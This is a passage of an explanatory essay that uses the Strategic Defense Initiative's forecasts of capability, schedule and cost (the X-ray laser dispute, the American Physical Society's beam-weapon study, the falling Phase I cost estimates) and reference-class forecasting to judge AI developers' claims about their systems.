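# Strategic defense forecasts and AI developers' forecasts: what the missile-defense record implies for AI claims

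## What the Strategic Defense Initiative promised, and what a reference class is

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was a United States research program on defense against ballistic missiles, the rockets that carry nuclear warheads between continents. President Ronald Reagan started it with a televised speech on March 23, 1983, and in 1984 the Defense Department created the SDI Organization (SDIO) to run it. The program's sponsors forecast what such a defense could do and when it might be ready, and within a few years they also forecast its cost. Their audience included the members of Congress who voted on the program's budget each year.

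Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) are now in a similar position. They forecast what their systems will soon be able to do, and they need investors, customers and governments to find those forecasts credible. More than forty years have passed since Reagan's speech, long enough to compare the missile-defense forecasts with what engineers built. This makes missile defense a useful comparison, though not necessarily a fair one.

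### What Reagan asked for

Since the 1960s, American strategy had rested on the reasoning that the Soviet Union would not attack if enough American nuclear forces would survive to strike back. In *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (1983), Reagan asked whether people could feel secure without that threat of retaliation if the United States could destroy missiles before they reached its own soil or that of its allies. He called on the country's scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", but said the task "may not be accomplished before the end of this century" and would take "probably decades of effort". A fair score of his forecast has to count these hedges as well as the goal.

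Officials gave different answers about how complete a defense Reagan wanted. In March 1984 Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger described the goal as a "thoroughly reliable and effective defense" against both ballistic and cruise missiles. The Congressional Budget Office's *Analysis of the Costs of the Administration's Strategic Defense Initiative, 1985-1989* (1984) pointed out that the program's money covered only ballistic missiles. The Defense Department's *Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985) listed aims ranging from "a better basis for deterring aggression" to eliminating the missile threat altogether, and insisted that the goal had never changed.

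Congress's Office of Technology Assessment read the program more narrowly in *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985). It wrote that the program did not appear to aim to protect the whole population against a determined Soviet effort. It described a longer scenario in which the two superpowers would deploy defenses while negotiating deep cuts in their missiles. The difference matters for scoring because a system that stops half of an attack might strengthen deterrence but would come nowhere near making nuclear weapons obsolete.

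### A missile's flight, and the weapons proposed against it

Engineers divide the flight of a long-range missile into phases, and each phase gives the defender a different problem.

In the boost phase the rocket engines are still burning, so the exhaust is bright and easy to detect, and all the warheads are still aboard a single target. Destroying one booster then would spare the rest of the defense 10 to 100 or more objects later. But the Defense Department's 1985 report put the length of this phase at 150 to 300 seconds, so weapons have to be within reach of the launch site almost at once, and a mass launch might require ten or more kills every second. SDI planners also counted a short post-boost phase, in which a small vehicle called the "bus" releases warheads and decoys one after another.

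The midcourse phase is the long coast through space, which lasts about 1,500 seconds by the Defense Department's figures. That leaves time for more than one shot, but there is no air to slow light objects, so a light decoy follows the same path as a warhead. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) gives balloons of aluminized plastic as an example of a decoy that can look like a warhead to the defender's sensors.

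The terminal phase begins when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere, and it lasts less than a minute. Air drag strips away the light decoys, but only in the last ten seconds or so. An interceptor therefore has to be close to whatever it defends, so covering a whole country takes a great many sites.

SDI planners proposed to attack missiles in every phase of flight, and they illustrated the benefit with multiplication. If three independent layers each let through 10 percent of what reaches them, the whole defense lets through 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. The largest attack that the Pentagon's planners considered had more than 30,000 warheads, so about 30 would still arrive. The 10 percent was an assumption, not a measurement, and was meant to show that three ordinary layers would probably cost less than one nearly perfect layer. If the boost-phase layer let through half the missiles instead,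 the total would rise to 0.5 percent, or 150 warheads. Even that figure is optimistic, because the surviving boosters would release many more warheads and decoys for the later layers to sort.

The weapons were of two kinds. Kinetic weapons destroy a target by striking it. The main version was a rocket-launched "hit-to-kill" interceptor, based on the ground or in orbit, that would steer itself into a booster or warhead. Directed-energy weapons fire a beam, which arrives almost instantly and so suits the short boost phase. Some designs put chemical lasers in orbit. Others kept the laser on the ground and bounced its beam off a relay mirror in space to a second mirror, which would focus it on the missile. The laser would either heat the missile until it failed or crush its structure with the shock from a single pulse. Particle-beam designs used an accelerator in orbit to fire fast atoms.

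The most exotic proposal, included in a 1984 Office of Technology Assessment background paper on boost-phase weapons, was an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion. Defense officials mainly emphasized nonnuclear weapons and described the nuclear research as a way to understand the technology and as a hedge against Soviet work.

### Who did the work

SDIO set the program's direction and distributed the money. Its head, Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, reported directly to the Secretary of Defense. The armed services and several defense agencies carried out the research, much of it through contractors. The Energy Department, which owned the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, received separate funding for X-ray lasers and for nuclear power sources in space.

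*Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (Conahan, 1991), testimony from the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, reported $20.9 billion in SDIO research funding for fiscal years 1985 through 1991. Of that, $6.3 billion went to sensors, $4.9 billion to beam weapons and $4.8 billion to interceptors. The total excludes $1.6 billion in Energy Department funding.

Expertise and financial interest were hard to separate, because some of the people qualified to judge whether a space laser could work had employers who might build it. The outside panel that advised the Office of Technology Assessment on its 1985 study included people from the Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia weapons laboratories and from Lockheed, Rockwell and Martin Marietta, as well as physicists such as Richard Garwin of IBM and Sidney Drell of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center.

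Here, an interested forecaster is a person or organization that gains money, support or standing if others believe its forecast. SDIO and its contractors were interested forecasters. The term does not imply dishonesty, and an interested forecaster can be sincere and can also be right.

### Capability, date and cost

"SDI will work" is too loose a forecast to check. It helps to split the sponsors' statements into three kinds.

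A capability forecast concerns what a system will do. The first official one came from a panel of more than 50 scientists and engineers, led by James Fletcher, which the Pentagon convened after Reagan's speech. The Department of Defense's *Defensive Technologies Study* (1984), the panel's published summary, stated that new technologies held "great promise" for eliminating the missile threat. In its cover letter, the under secretary for research and engineering was confident that American ingenuity "will make the President's vision a reality". The panel more cautiously concluded that its research program could lead to an effective defense, and that ways to keep the defense's own components from being destroyed in an attack "remain to be worked out".

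A date forecast is a prediction of when something will happen, and it matters which event the date refers to. The Fletcher panel aimed for a decision in the early 1990s on whether to start developing a full system, and for an effective defense some time in the 21st century. The Congressional Budget Office expected most of the weapons to arrive early in the 21st century. The early-1990s date was also a conditional forecast, one that holds only if a stated condition is met. The panel had drawn up two schedules, one at the pre-SDI funding level and one that ran as fast as the technology allowed. Only the faster schedule led to a decision by the early 1990s.

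In 1984 the Administration planned to spend nearly $26 billion over six years on research for the Strategic Defense Initiative, and the Congressional Budget Office thought it too early to do more than speculate about the cost of a finished system. The program's office, SDIO, later estimated the cost of a first deployment, called Phase I, and its estimates fell by more than half in two years.

A program can miss on one of these and succeed on the others. It can also trade one for another, since a sponsor who quietly lowers the capability can often keep the date and the budget. Anyone who checks only the schedule will then record a success.

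In discussing how the Soviet Union would respond to a defense, the *Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* admitted that the time scale lay beyond "anyone's ability to make accurate forecasts". The Soviet response bears on the defense's capability because a defense that stops today's missiles may not stop the ones an opponent builds in reply.

### The outside view

The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) offer one way for an outsider to judge a forecast about a project that he understands less well than the people running it. *Intuitive Prediction*, their report funded by the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, distinguishes singular from distributional information. Singular information concerns the case at hand, such as the plot and author of a new novel. Distributional information concerns how similar cases turned out, such as the usual sales of novels.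 People rely heavily on singular information, even when they have little of it, and neglect distributional information.

Planners who do this underestimate time and cost even without wishful thinking, because many things can go wrong. A building opens on schedule only if none of them do. If there are ten possible causes of delay, each independent and with a one-in-ten chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Kahneman and Tversky proposed asking how long such projects usually take instead of listing the ways a plan might fail. This approach is now known as the outside view. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Dan Lovallo later blamed overly optimistic forecasts on the "inside view" of a problem.

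*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg 2006) retells Kahneman's favorite illustration, which came from a project of his own. A team writing a school curriculum in Israel estimated that it would finish in 18 to 30 months. One member, an expert in the field, then tried to recall comparable teams. About 40 percent had given up, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished eight years later. In *McKinsey Quarterly*, Kahneman warned that such a close match with the comparable teams was "surely a fluke". The outside view should give a rough estimate, and here it showed that the team's own estimate was far too low.

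A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to a new case for their results to inform a forecast. In this story, it was the earlier curriculum teams. A base rate is the share of cases in that class that had a given outcome, such as the 40 percent of teams that gave up.

Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning scholar, turned the idea into a procedure for public works. The forecaster chooses a class of finished projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a true comparison, finds the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution. For British roads, Flyvbjerg used 172 finished projects. Half overran their estimates by 15 percent or less, and four-fifths by 32 percent or less.

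Suppose engineers estimate that a new road will cost £100 million. The ministry should budget £115 million if it accepts an even chance of an overrun, and £132 million if it accepts only a one-in-five chance. It should not adjust these figures for the engineers' reasons for thinking this road is special, unless they have evidence that they estimate better than their predecessors did.

Kahneman and Tversky left more room for the expert. Their corrected forecast is

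class average + r × (expert's estimate − class average),

where r is the correlation between past predictions of this type and what then happened. If r is 0 the expert's opinion adds nothing and the forecast is simply the average; if r is 1 his estimate stands. Take an editor who expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when similar books average 4,000. If he can pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80 percent of the time, r is roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 0.6, and the corrected forecast is 8,800 copies. So the expert's track record decides how far to trust him, which is awkward when he has none.

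### Where the method strains

This method is hard to apply to missile defense and AI, first because it requires many past projects. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for an inquiry into a Canadian hydroelectric dam, puts the minimum at 20 to 30. SDI is one program. It contained many projects with their own dates and budgets, but they shared a sponsor and a political fate, so they are not independent cases in the way that 172 roads are.

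Flyvbjerg also concedes that a good reference class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies, and *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) accepts that the outside view may miss outcomes beyond all precedent. Kahneman and Tversky offered a partial solution. Two inventions may be impossible to compare in dollars but easy to compare in the percentage by which each exceeded its budget, because planners tend to be unrealistic in much the same ways everywhere. This works well for cost and tolerably for dates, but it is much less clear what the equivalent would be for capability.

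They also anticipated the objection that their method will almost never predict an exceptional result. They replied that a forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly labeling many ordinary ones exceptional. That is a strong argument over a long run of forecasts, but it is less reassuring to someone facing a single forecast, where being wrong about the exception could be the most damaging mistake.

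Forecasters' self-interest also makes their forecasts harder to judge. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) had reason to forecast success whether or not success was likely, and a company raising money for AI has the same reason today. Yet such forecasters often know the technology better than anyone who might check their claims. What should a reader infer from a forecast when the forecaster needs people to believe it?

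## Claims for laser weapons, and the physicists who disputed them

The X-ray laser is a useful case because both sides of the argument over it survive in writing. Physicists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, told senior officials what the device would do. The manager responsible for the program drafted corrections, but the laboratory's director preferred that he not send them.

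### The idea behind the X-ray laser

A laser amplifies light. An outside source, called the pump, adds energy to the atoms of a material. When light of the right wavelength passes one of these energized atoms, the atom releases its energy as more light traveling in the same direction. In an ordinary laser, mirrors send the light back and forth through the material many times. Hecht explains in *The History of the X-ray Laser* that amplifying X-rays is much harder, because the atoms lose their energy almost at once, so the pump has to deliver enormous power very quickly, and because conventional mirrors do not work.

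In 1975 two Livermore physicists, George Chapline and Lowell Wood, estimated that one kind of X-ray laser would need about a watt for every atom. A nuclear explosion could supply that much power through its intense flash of X-rays. In the design that leaked to the magazine *Aviation Week* in 1981, one bomb would power about 50 thin rods, each 1 to 2.5 meters long and aimed at a different missile. The flash would turn each rod into a plasma, a gas of charged atoms. X-rays traveling along the rod would pass more atoms than those leaving through its side and would grow stronger all the way, so a narrow beam would emerge from the end. The explosion would then destroy the device.

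Hecht notes that the rods had to point at 50 independently moving targets at once, and that the conventional explosives that start a nuclear detonation might shake them out of line. Still, the physics was sound enough for two laser designs to work in an underground nuclear test in November 1980. Wood and his mentor Edward Teller, who had led the development of the hydrogen bomb and helped found Livermore, soon began promoting the idea to the new Reagan administration.

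Whether such a laser could destroy a missile depended largely on its brightness, which is its power divided by the solid angle, or width of cone, into which the beam spreads. At a distance R,

power per square meter = brightness / R².

A beam that spreads by ten millionths of a radian is about 10 meters wide after 1,000 kilometers. If it spreads by only one millionth, it is 1 meter wide, and the same power falls on a hundredth of the area.

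Livermore's original concept, Excalibur, had a fixed brightness goal. Super-Excalibur, a different idea that grew out of theoretical calculations in early to mid 1984, had a much higher one. Its advocates thought they could direct the beams far more precisely and spoke of a single device producing many independently aimable beams. By the end of 1984, Livermore had begun experiments on some components but had not tried the concept in a nuclear test.

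### Teller's letters and Woodruff's drafts

In 1987 Representative George Brown asked the General Accounting Office (GAO) to compare what Teller and Wood had told officials with what Livermore's managers had told the same people. Frank Conahan reported the results in June 1988. Much of the material was secret, so his unclassified version often replaces dates with phrases such as "in the foreseeable future". Nobody can score those dates exactly from the public record.

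On December 22, 1983, six days after another successful test, Teller wrote to George Keyworth, the president's science adviser. He reported that three measured factors were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the program was ready for engineering. Roy Woodruff, Livermore's associate director for nuclear design, thought this premature. Within a week he had drafted a letter that weakened the phrase to "solid qualitative agreement". He also wanted Keyworth to know that many physics questions remained open and that scientists still had to run critical experiments to judge whether a weapon was feasible.

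Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, saw no need for the letter. He told Conahan's reviewers that Keyworth was a knowledgeable physicist who had already heard briefings on the program and knew Teller to be a "technical optimist". Teller explained that the scientific question had been whether an X-ray laser could work at all, and that once a test had answered it, he considered everything left to be engineering. Theoretical physicists can defensibly use "engineering" that way, but an official deciding on a budget could easily take it to mean that Livermore knew how to build the weapon. George Miller, who later succeeded Woodruff, said in 1988 that the laser had not been ready for engineering in 1983 and still was not.

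Teller made stronger claims in his next letters, dated December 28, 1984. He told Paul Nitze, the chief arms control negotiator, that Super-Excalibur seemed likely to make the X-ray laser "a really telling strategic defense technology", and that a single module the size of an executive desk "could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force" if the missiles rose into its field of view. He wrote to Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, that the concept might be "accomplished in principle" within a few years, given moderate support and "considerable luck".

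Woodruff drafted a reply to Nitze on January 31, 1985. He wrote that at current funding, Livermore could not achieve even the original Excalibur brightness by the end of the century. With about $150 million a year for several years, it could do so in the foreseeable future, but a full weapon would take further years and several billion dollars. He judged a device like the one Teller described "Not impossible, but very unlikely."

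Batzel again preferred that the letter stay in the laboratory. He argued that nothing in Teller's letters violated the laws of physics and that they contained many qualifiers, including "in principle". He did not dispute Woodruff's technical comments, but he objected to Woodruff discussing specific funding with Nitze, because budget requests were supposed to go through the Energy Department. He suggested that Woodruff make his case in person.

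Woodruff did so, and spent about two hours with Nitze on February 7, 1985, but left nothing in writing. He had sent Keyworth a memorandum in January 1984 and met him briefly a month later. He did not contact McFarlane, because he assumed that Batzel would object to that letter as well. He did not reach William Casey, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency, either, because he could not arrange a meeting. Wood had briefed Casey in April 1985, using artist's drawings of a weapon that existed only as a calculation.

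Woodruff gave up his post that October. The Los Angeles Times article *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* made public the grievance he later filed with the University of California, which ran the laboratory. In the article, a university official called the dispute "a valid difference of opinion".

### GAO's findings and their limits

Conahan found that Livermore's official channel, which included Woodruff, had made statements similar to most of those Woodruff objected to. Woodruff's January 1984 memorandum to Keyworth described two of the three disputed factors as being in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions, wording that was, if anything, stronger than Teller's. Soon after Teller's 1984 letters, Woodruff and other managers began mentioning the Super-Excalibur goal in their own presentations, although they gave no date for reaching it.

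The reviewers also asked Livermore scientists who knew the program whether the challenged statements were accurate, and the scientists did not generally agree. Most who gave an opinion thought it conceivable, or at least not impossible, to reach the Super-Excalibur goal within a few years, especially with considerable support. Two outside investigators for the Energy Department, one a former director of Livermore, had already concluded that Teller and Wood were optimistic but had spoken as individuals. The officials who received Teller and Wood's claims said they did not feel misled.

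These findings clear Teller of less than they seem to. The reviewers used the official channel's information as their standard without verifying it, and did not try to determine whether either side was correct. If the whole laboratory was too optimistic, Teller's statements could match the laboratory's and still be wrong. The reviewers also did not search the official records for anything like the desk-sized weapon, because it was only a possible use of a theoretical concept. When a House committee asked Batzel in February 1986 whether any data supported the claim about that weapon, he said there were none at that stage, though he later added that no data refuted it.

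Representative Pete Stark called the GAO report "inaccurate, misleading, and biased" and asked the agency to retract it. The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989) reported that GAO refused. GAO acknowledged that some of the Livermore scientists might since have changed their opinions, but it had verified that it accurately reported what they said at the time. This is a reasonable defense of the auditors' work, but it does not show whether the forecast was accurate.

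A forecast can sound more certain by the time it reaches a policymaker, even if nobody lies. Teller made his claims in private letters, and two of the four senior recipients of the disputed claims never heard Woodruff's objections. Nitze did hear them, but in a conversation, which leaves less of a record than a letter. Teller also left out some qualifiers. Livermore's official dates for Excalibur assumed a level of funding that never arrived, and the estimate slipped by a few years between June 1982 and February 1983. Yet in the sentence that Woodruff challenged, Teller told Nitze that "we expect to be able to realize this advance", without mentioning funding.

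Woodruff softened his own warning in the same way. In early February 1985 he circulated a draft inside the laboratory which warned that it was "much too early to sell this as anything more than a concept". The version he sent to the Energy Department omitted that warning, although it did note that the physics might prove difficult. Managers who want their programs to survive have reason to soften such warnings, even if, like Woodruff, they complain about overselling.

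Some corrections did reach officials. GAO's *SDI Program* (1986) found that Livermore presented test results to SDIO in June 1985 and gave it revised figures in July. No one disputed that the device had lased, but the intense pulse had interfered with the instruments that measured its power. Wood had briefed Casey in April using the uncorrected results.

Energy Secretary John Herrington said that the scientists should fight out such disputes inside the laboratory, and added, "I put my money on Dr. Teller," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*.

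### The American Physical Society's study

Classification made such claims hard to check from outside the program. The American Physical Society, the main professional body of American physicists, had decided in November 1983 to produce an unclassified assessment of all the beam weapons. The Pentagon's research chief, Richard DeLauer, encouraged it, according to Physics Today.

Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard and Kumar Patel of AT&T Bell Laboratories led the study group, which included staff from the Air Force Weapons Laboratory and Sandia and received classified briefings. Physics Today reported that the society funded the study along with two foundations, which gave $200,000 each. The group therefore had inside knowledge of the technology and less to gain from an optimistic finding, although some members worked for laboratories with SDI contracts.

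The American Physical Society's *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons* came out in April 1987. The study group estimated that every candidate weapon needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider it for missile defense. For most of them the gap was much larger:

| Weapon | Achieved by 1987 | Needed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen or deuterium fluoride chemical laser | More than 200 kilowatts (later corrected to more than 1 megawatt) | At least 20 megawatts | 100 times (20 times after correction) |
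| Atomic iodine chemical laser | 5 kilowatts | At least 500 megawatts | 100,000 times |
| Excimer laser, which fires ultraviolet pulses | About 10 kilojoules per pulse | At least 100 megajoules | 10,000 times |
| Free-electron laser, which draws light from an electron beam, at a wavelength of 1 micrometer | About 1 megawatt peak | 100,000 to 1 million megawatts peak | 100,000 to 1 million times |
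| Neutral particle beam | The required current, at too low a voltage | A few hundred million volts | 100 times in voltage and in duty cycle (the share of time the beam is on) |

Tests of the X-ray laser had demonstrated lasing, but no one had shown that a militarily useful version was possible. More power would not be enough for any of the others, because their mirrors, aiming and power supplies also needed large improvements and all of these had to work together. Clouds could also block ground-based lasers. The group calculated that it would take five widely separated sites to have a 99.7 percent chance of clear sky over at least one.

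In its most quoted finding, the group estimated that even "in the best of circumstances" it would take a decade or more of intensive research to learn enough to make an informed decision about whether such weapons could be effective and survive an attack. Building them would come afterward. The group judged that no one could foresee beam weapons forming a substantial part of a missile defense before 2000. It found too little information to decide whether the weapons were possible.

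The group also warned that people often make very optimistic predictions about technologies at an early stage. It said that when a technology needs to improve by several powers of ten, engineers will probably need new discoveries on the way, and that moving such a technology into engineering too early can freeze the design at an inadequate level and take money from better ideas. Teller had declared the X-ray laser ready for engineering more than three years earlier.

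### The replies

The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) called the American Physical Society study's conclusions "subjective and unduly pessimistic". SDIO's *Perspectives On The American Physical Society Directed Energy Report* (1987) contains its objections and those of its allies. SDIO argued that recent progress had already made the study out of date. For example, researchers had shortened the wavelength of their free-electron laser by a factor of 800 and made its electron source a hundred times brighter. SDIO also complained, fairly, that the body of the study contained no analysis to support the ten-year estimate. Petras Avizonis of the Air Force Weapons Laboratory, a member of the study group, partly agreed. He called the figure a "tremendous" overgeneralization and said that the work might take longer or a lot less.

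Lowell Wood and Gregory Canavan, a physicist at Los Alamos, made a more aggressive case to a group of House Republicans on May 19, 1987. They claimed to have found errors of 10 to 100 times, all of which made defense look harder than it was. Four of their main examples were:

- **Chemical lasers.** The summary put existing power at 200 kilowatts, while the body of the same study acknowledged more than a million watts.
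- **Excimer lasers.** The study called for a billion watts, but Wood and Canavan got six million when they put the study's own numbers into its formula.
- **Particle beams.** A current of 0.1 ampere at 100 million volts carries 10 megawatts. At three watts of electricity for each watt of beam, the weapon would need 30 megawatts, not the billion watts in the study.
- **Satellites.** The study allowed 100 to 700 kilowatts for routine operation, but SDI's planned satellites needed only a few.

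Supporters of SDI attacked the study for giving too low a number for chemical lasers. The number was wrong, but according to *Physics Today* (1987), it had come from SDIO. The study group's early draft had the correct number, which SDIO changed during the security review. SDIO relented after *Aviation Week* published the true figure, and the physicists then corrected the chapter but forgot to correct the summary.

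Patel answered the excimer charge by saying that Canavan had used a formula meant for X-rays, though he admitted that the section lacked a clear label. Physics Today attributed many of the remaining disputes, including the one over particle beams, to different assumptions. But the critics seem to have had a point about particle beams. Even at 300 million volts, which is in the range the study group wanted, the critics' arithmetic gives about 90 megawatts, less than a tenth of the study's figure. Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel (1987) then argued over ten technical points one by one in *Debate on APS directed energy weapons study*.

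Wood also questioned the motives of the study's reviewers, saying that at least four of the six had opposed SDI or privately doubted it. Canavan rejected this accusation. He told Physics Today that "there was no cabal" and that the fault lay in the panel's math.

Once the chemical-laser figure is corrected, the two sides' estimates look surprisingly close. The physicists put the gap at a factor of about 20, and Wood and Canavan put it at less than 10. They disagreed much more about what it would take to close a gap of that size in a working weapon. Wood and Canavan said the study's decade-long time scales were "no surprise" to people in the field, but they told the same audience that the chances of an effective missile defense within the next decade were "quite reasonable". They may have been counting partly on other weapons, but only a listener who knew the field well would have noticed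 the difference.

### What became of the lasers

The X-ray laser program had already peaked when the public argument began. According to Hecht, the Goldstone test on December 28, 1985, showed that the beam was dimmer than scientists had thought, and attempts to focus it failed. Underground tests continued until the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992. Stars and Stripes (1992), drawing on William Broad's book *Teller's War*, reported that Teller had claimed the laser's potential could be proved by the end of the 1980s. It said his claim about the Soviet missile force "never came close to being substantiated".

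The program cost $1.8 billion, according to an Associated Press tally cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Bad Time for More Star Wars*. Livermore's managers could still say that the money had not come when their schedules required it. A sponsor who misses the date in a conditional forecast can nearly always point to a condition that was not fully met.

The free-electron laser never came near the billion watts of average power that the study group thought necessary for a weapon, but it succeeded as a scientific instrument. A machine in Hamburg began supplying researchers with ultraviolet light and soft X-rays in 2005, and Livermore helped build a more powerful one at Stanford for studying proteins and fast chemical reactions. Chapline and Wood had foreseen the method and some of these uses in their 1975 paper, and that forecast held up much better than Wood's forecast about weapons.

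Chemical lasers, the oldest of the technologies, got the furthest. SDI's Alpha laser first fired in April 1989, in a chamber that simulated space. The beam lasted a fifth of a second, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Star Wars’ Weapon Tested at TRW Plant Near San Clemente*. The National Interest's *Zenith Star* recounts that planners had hoped to test a chemical laser in orbit in 1994, but the test never took place. In 1996 the Pentagon began a program to mount a laser on a Boeing jet. The aircraft never got past testing and went into storage in 2012, The Baylor Lariat (2012) reported.

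The American Physical Society's group was right that missile defenses would have no substantial beam-weapon component before 2000, though it is easier to predict that a technology won't be ready by a given date than to predict when it will be. George Pake, who chaired the study's review committee, noted in April 1987 that SDIO itself was now emphasizing kinetic weapons for the near term and planned to use beam weapons mostly to tell warheads from decoys.

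## How the estimated cost of the first phase fell by more than half

By mid-1987 SDIO had a design for Phase I, the first deployment, that was definite enough to price. It left beam weapons for later and relied on hit-to-kill interceptors, some stored in orbiting carrier satellites and some on the ground. Satellites and ground-launched probes would track the targets, and a computer network would manage the battle. Dombey (1988), in *Budgetary Effects of Deploying a Strategic Defense System, 1993-2002*, wrote for the Congressional Budget Office that Phase I would give limited protection against a large Soviet attack but would not prevent substantial destruction.

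SDIO gave four estimates of what it would cost to develop and deploy Phase I:

| Date | Estimate (billions of fiscal 1988 dollars) | Design |
|---|---|---|
| June 1987 | 75.6 to 145.7 | A range of systems with different capabilities |
| June 1988 | 115.4 | About 300 orbiting carriers |
| October 1988 | 69.1 | About 150 smaller, simpler carriers |
| 1989, announced February 1990 | 55.3 | Brilliant Pebbles, small interceptors that orbit singly, without carriers |

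### Reading the four figures

The size of the fall depends on the starting point. The October 1988 estimate was 53 percent below the top of the 1987 range but only 9 percent below the bottom. Later accounts usually start from the top, $145.7 billion, partly because a House subcommittee asked GAO to explain the fall from that number. The June 1988 estimate was a single figure rather than a range, and the last estimate was 52 percent below it.

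Inflation also makes the estimates hard to compare. The October 1988 estimate of $69.1 billion equals about $74 billion in 1990 dollars, according to CBO's *Strategic Defenses* (1989), and about $89 billion in the dollars of the years when SDIO would spend it. In January 1990 GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1990) put the cost of completing Phase I at $87 billion, and that July GAO's *Strategic Defense System* (1990) gave a range of $69.6 billion to $87 billion. The higher figure is probably the October 1988 estimate with inflation added and past spending taken out, and the lower one is probably the Brilliant Pebbles version on the same basis, so neither shows that the price had gone back up.

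Sources also date the last estimate differently. GAO's Frank Conahan placed it in 1989, while GAO's *Implications of SDIO's Changing Ballistic Missile Defense Architecture* (1991) dated the addition of Brilliant Pebbles to January 1990. The Pentagon publicly announced a cost "near $55 billion" in February, about two weeks after President Bush had asked Congress for nearly $1 billion more than it had given the program that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cost Projection for 'Star Wars' Is Slashed 20%*.

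All four figures exclude the cost of operating Phase I, which would have been another $2.8 billion a year. They also exclude the later phases, which were supposed to protect the population and whose cost SDIO had not estimated. Dombey calculated that if each later phase cost as much as the first, the program would need an average of $33 billion to $63 billion a year from 1998 to 2002. By comparison, the budget for all American strategic nuclear forces had peaked at about $40 billion in 1984.

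### What brought the price down

The Defense Department decided that it could not afford the mid-1988 design of Phase I, and SDIO revised it again. In *Electronic Message From Robert Linhard of the National Security Council Staff*, Linhard recalled that a Phase I cost of $120 billion "had made Frank choke", presumably meaning Frank Carlucci, the Secretary of Defense. About half of that cost was for 300 orbiting "garages" with ten interceptors each.

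Conahan (1989), in *GAO's Views on SDIO's Phase I Cost Estimate*, traced the whole fall of $76.6 billion from the 1987 high estimate to the October 1988 figure. His staff examined four parts of the system that accounted for 85 percent of it. One of these, the computer and communications network, rose by $0.3 billion. The others break down as follows, in billions of fiscal 1988 dollars:

| Cause of the reduction | Space-Based Interceptor | Ground-launched tracking probes | Satellite launches | Total |
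|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer weapons and sensors | 18.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 20.1 |
| Changed designs and rockets | 18.7 | 4.4 | 6.8 | 29.9 |
| Different cost models | 14.1 | 0.7 | – | 14.8 |
| Corrected arithmetic | – | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **51.6** | **6.0** | **7.7** | **65.3** |
| Support costs cut by deferring development (reported in 1990) | – | – | – | 2.0 |

The last row comes from Conahan's follow-up report of May 1990 and is not included in the total. SDIO achieved that saving by moving development costs into later programs, so taxpayers would still have paid them. Conahan also attributed a $19.3 billion reduction to changes in quantities, designs, cost models and support combined. That figure matches none of the differences between SDIO's published totals, so it probably covers only part of the system.

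SDIO planned to buy 51 percent fewer orbiting interceptors than in the 1987 high case because it expected each one to be more capable. On paper, the smaller fleet still met the military's requirement. SDIO also shifted some of the work to ground-based interceptors, raising their number from about 1,000 to about 1,700, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panels Skeptical of $46-Billion Cut in Early Phase of ‘Star Wars’*.

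Some of the design changes simplified the hardware, such as a smaller carrier without its own fire-control system. Others trimmed the development program. SDIO would hire one contractor instead of two for full-scale development, and it dropped planned tests in space as well as some later flight tests. Those cuts lowered the estimated cost, but they also removed chances to find out whether the weapon worked while it was still cheap to fix.

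Some of the savings came from a change in cost models. Before a design is finished, engineers estimate its cost with a parametric model, a set of formulas that relate the costs of past systems to features such as weight. The estimate depends on which past systems are used. For the tracking probes, SDIO first used a model built from satellite data, since the probes would work in space. The Army later used one built from missile and radar data, because the probes would sit on the ground and spend only a short time in space. The Army's choice seems reasonable, and it cut the estimate by $0.7 billion.

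The cost model for the Space-Based Interceptor is harder to defend. The 1987 version drew on older systems built one at a time. SDIO chose it to be conservative and counted no savings from better technology or manufacturing. The Air Force's 1988 version counted both, and the estimate fell by $14.1 billion. Nobody had yet built the interceptor, so the saving was a forecast of technical progress.

The launch estimates also depended on a forecast. In 1987 SDIO expected a new rocket, the Advanced Launch System, to cut launch costs by 90 percent, from $3,000 to about $300 a pound. It estimated that the rocket's development and launch facilities would cost $17.5 billion, and its high estimate assumed that NASA and the Air Force would share that cost equally with it. By October 1988 the rocket was clearly going to be too late for Phase I. SDIO switched to an adapted version of an existing missile,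 which cost less to develop, so dropping the optimistic assumption about the new rocket lowered the estimate. A year later the manager of the rocket program expected savings of about 50 percent, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Scaled-Down Look of Star Wars* (1989).

GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1991) confirmed that the final drop, from $69.1 billion to $55.3 billion, came from replacing the Space-Based Interceptor with Brilliant Pebbles. At that point, the Livermore laboratory had not fully demonstrated that the idea worked. The Heritage Foundation, an outside supporter, suggested in *Brilliant Pebbles* that the change could save as much as $44 billion, about three times what SDIO claimed.

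### Errors, optimism and the Pentagon's own doubts

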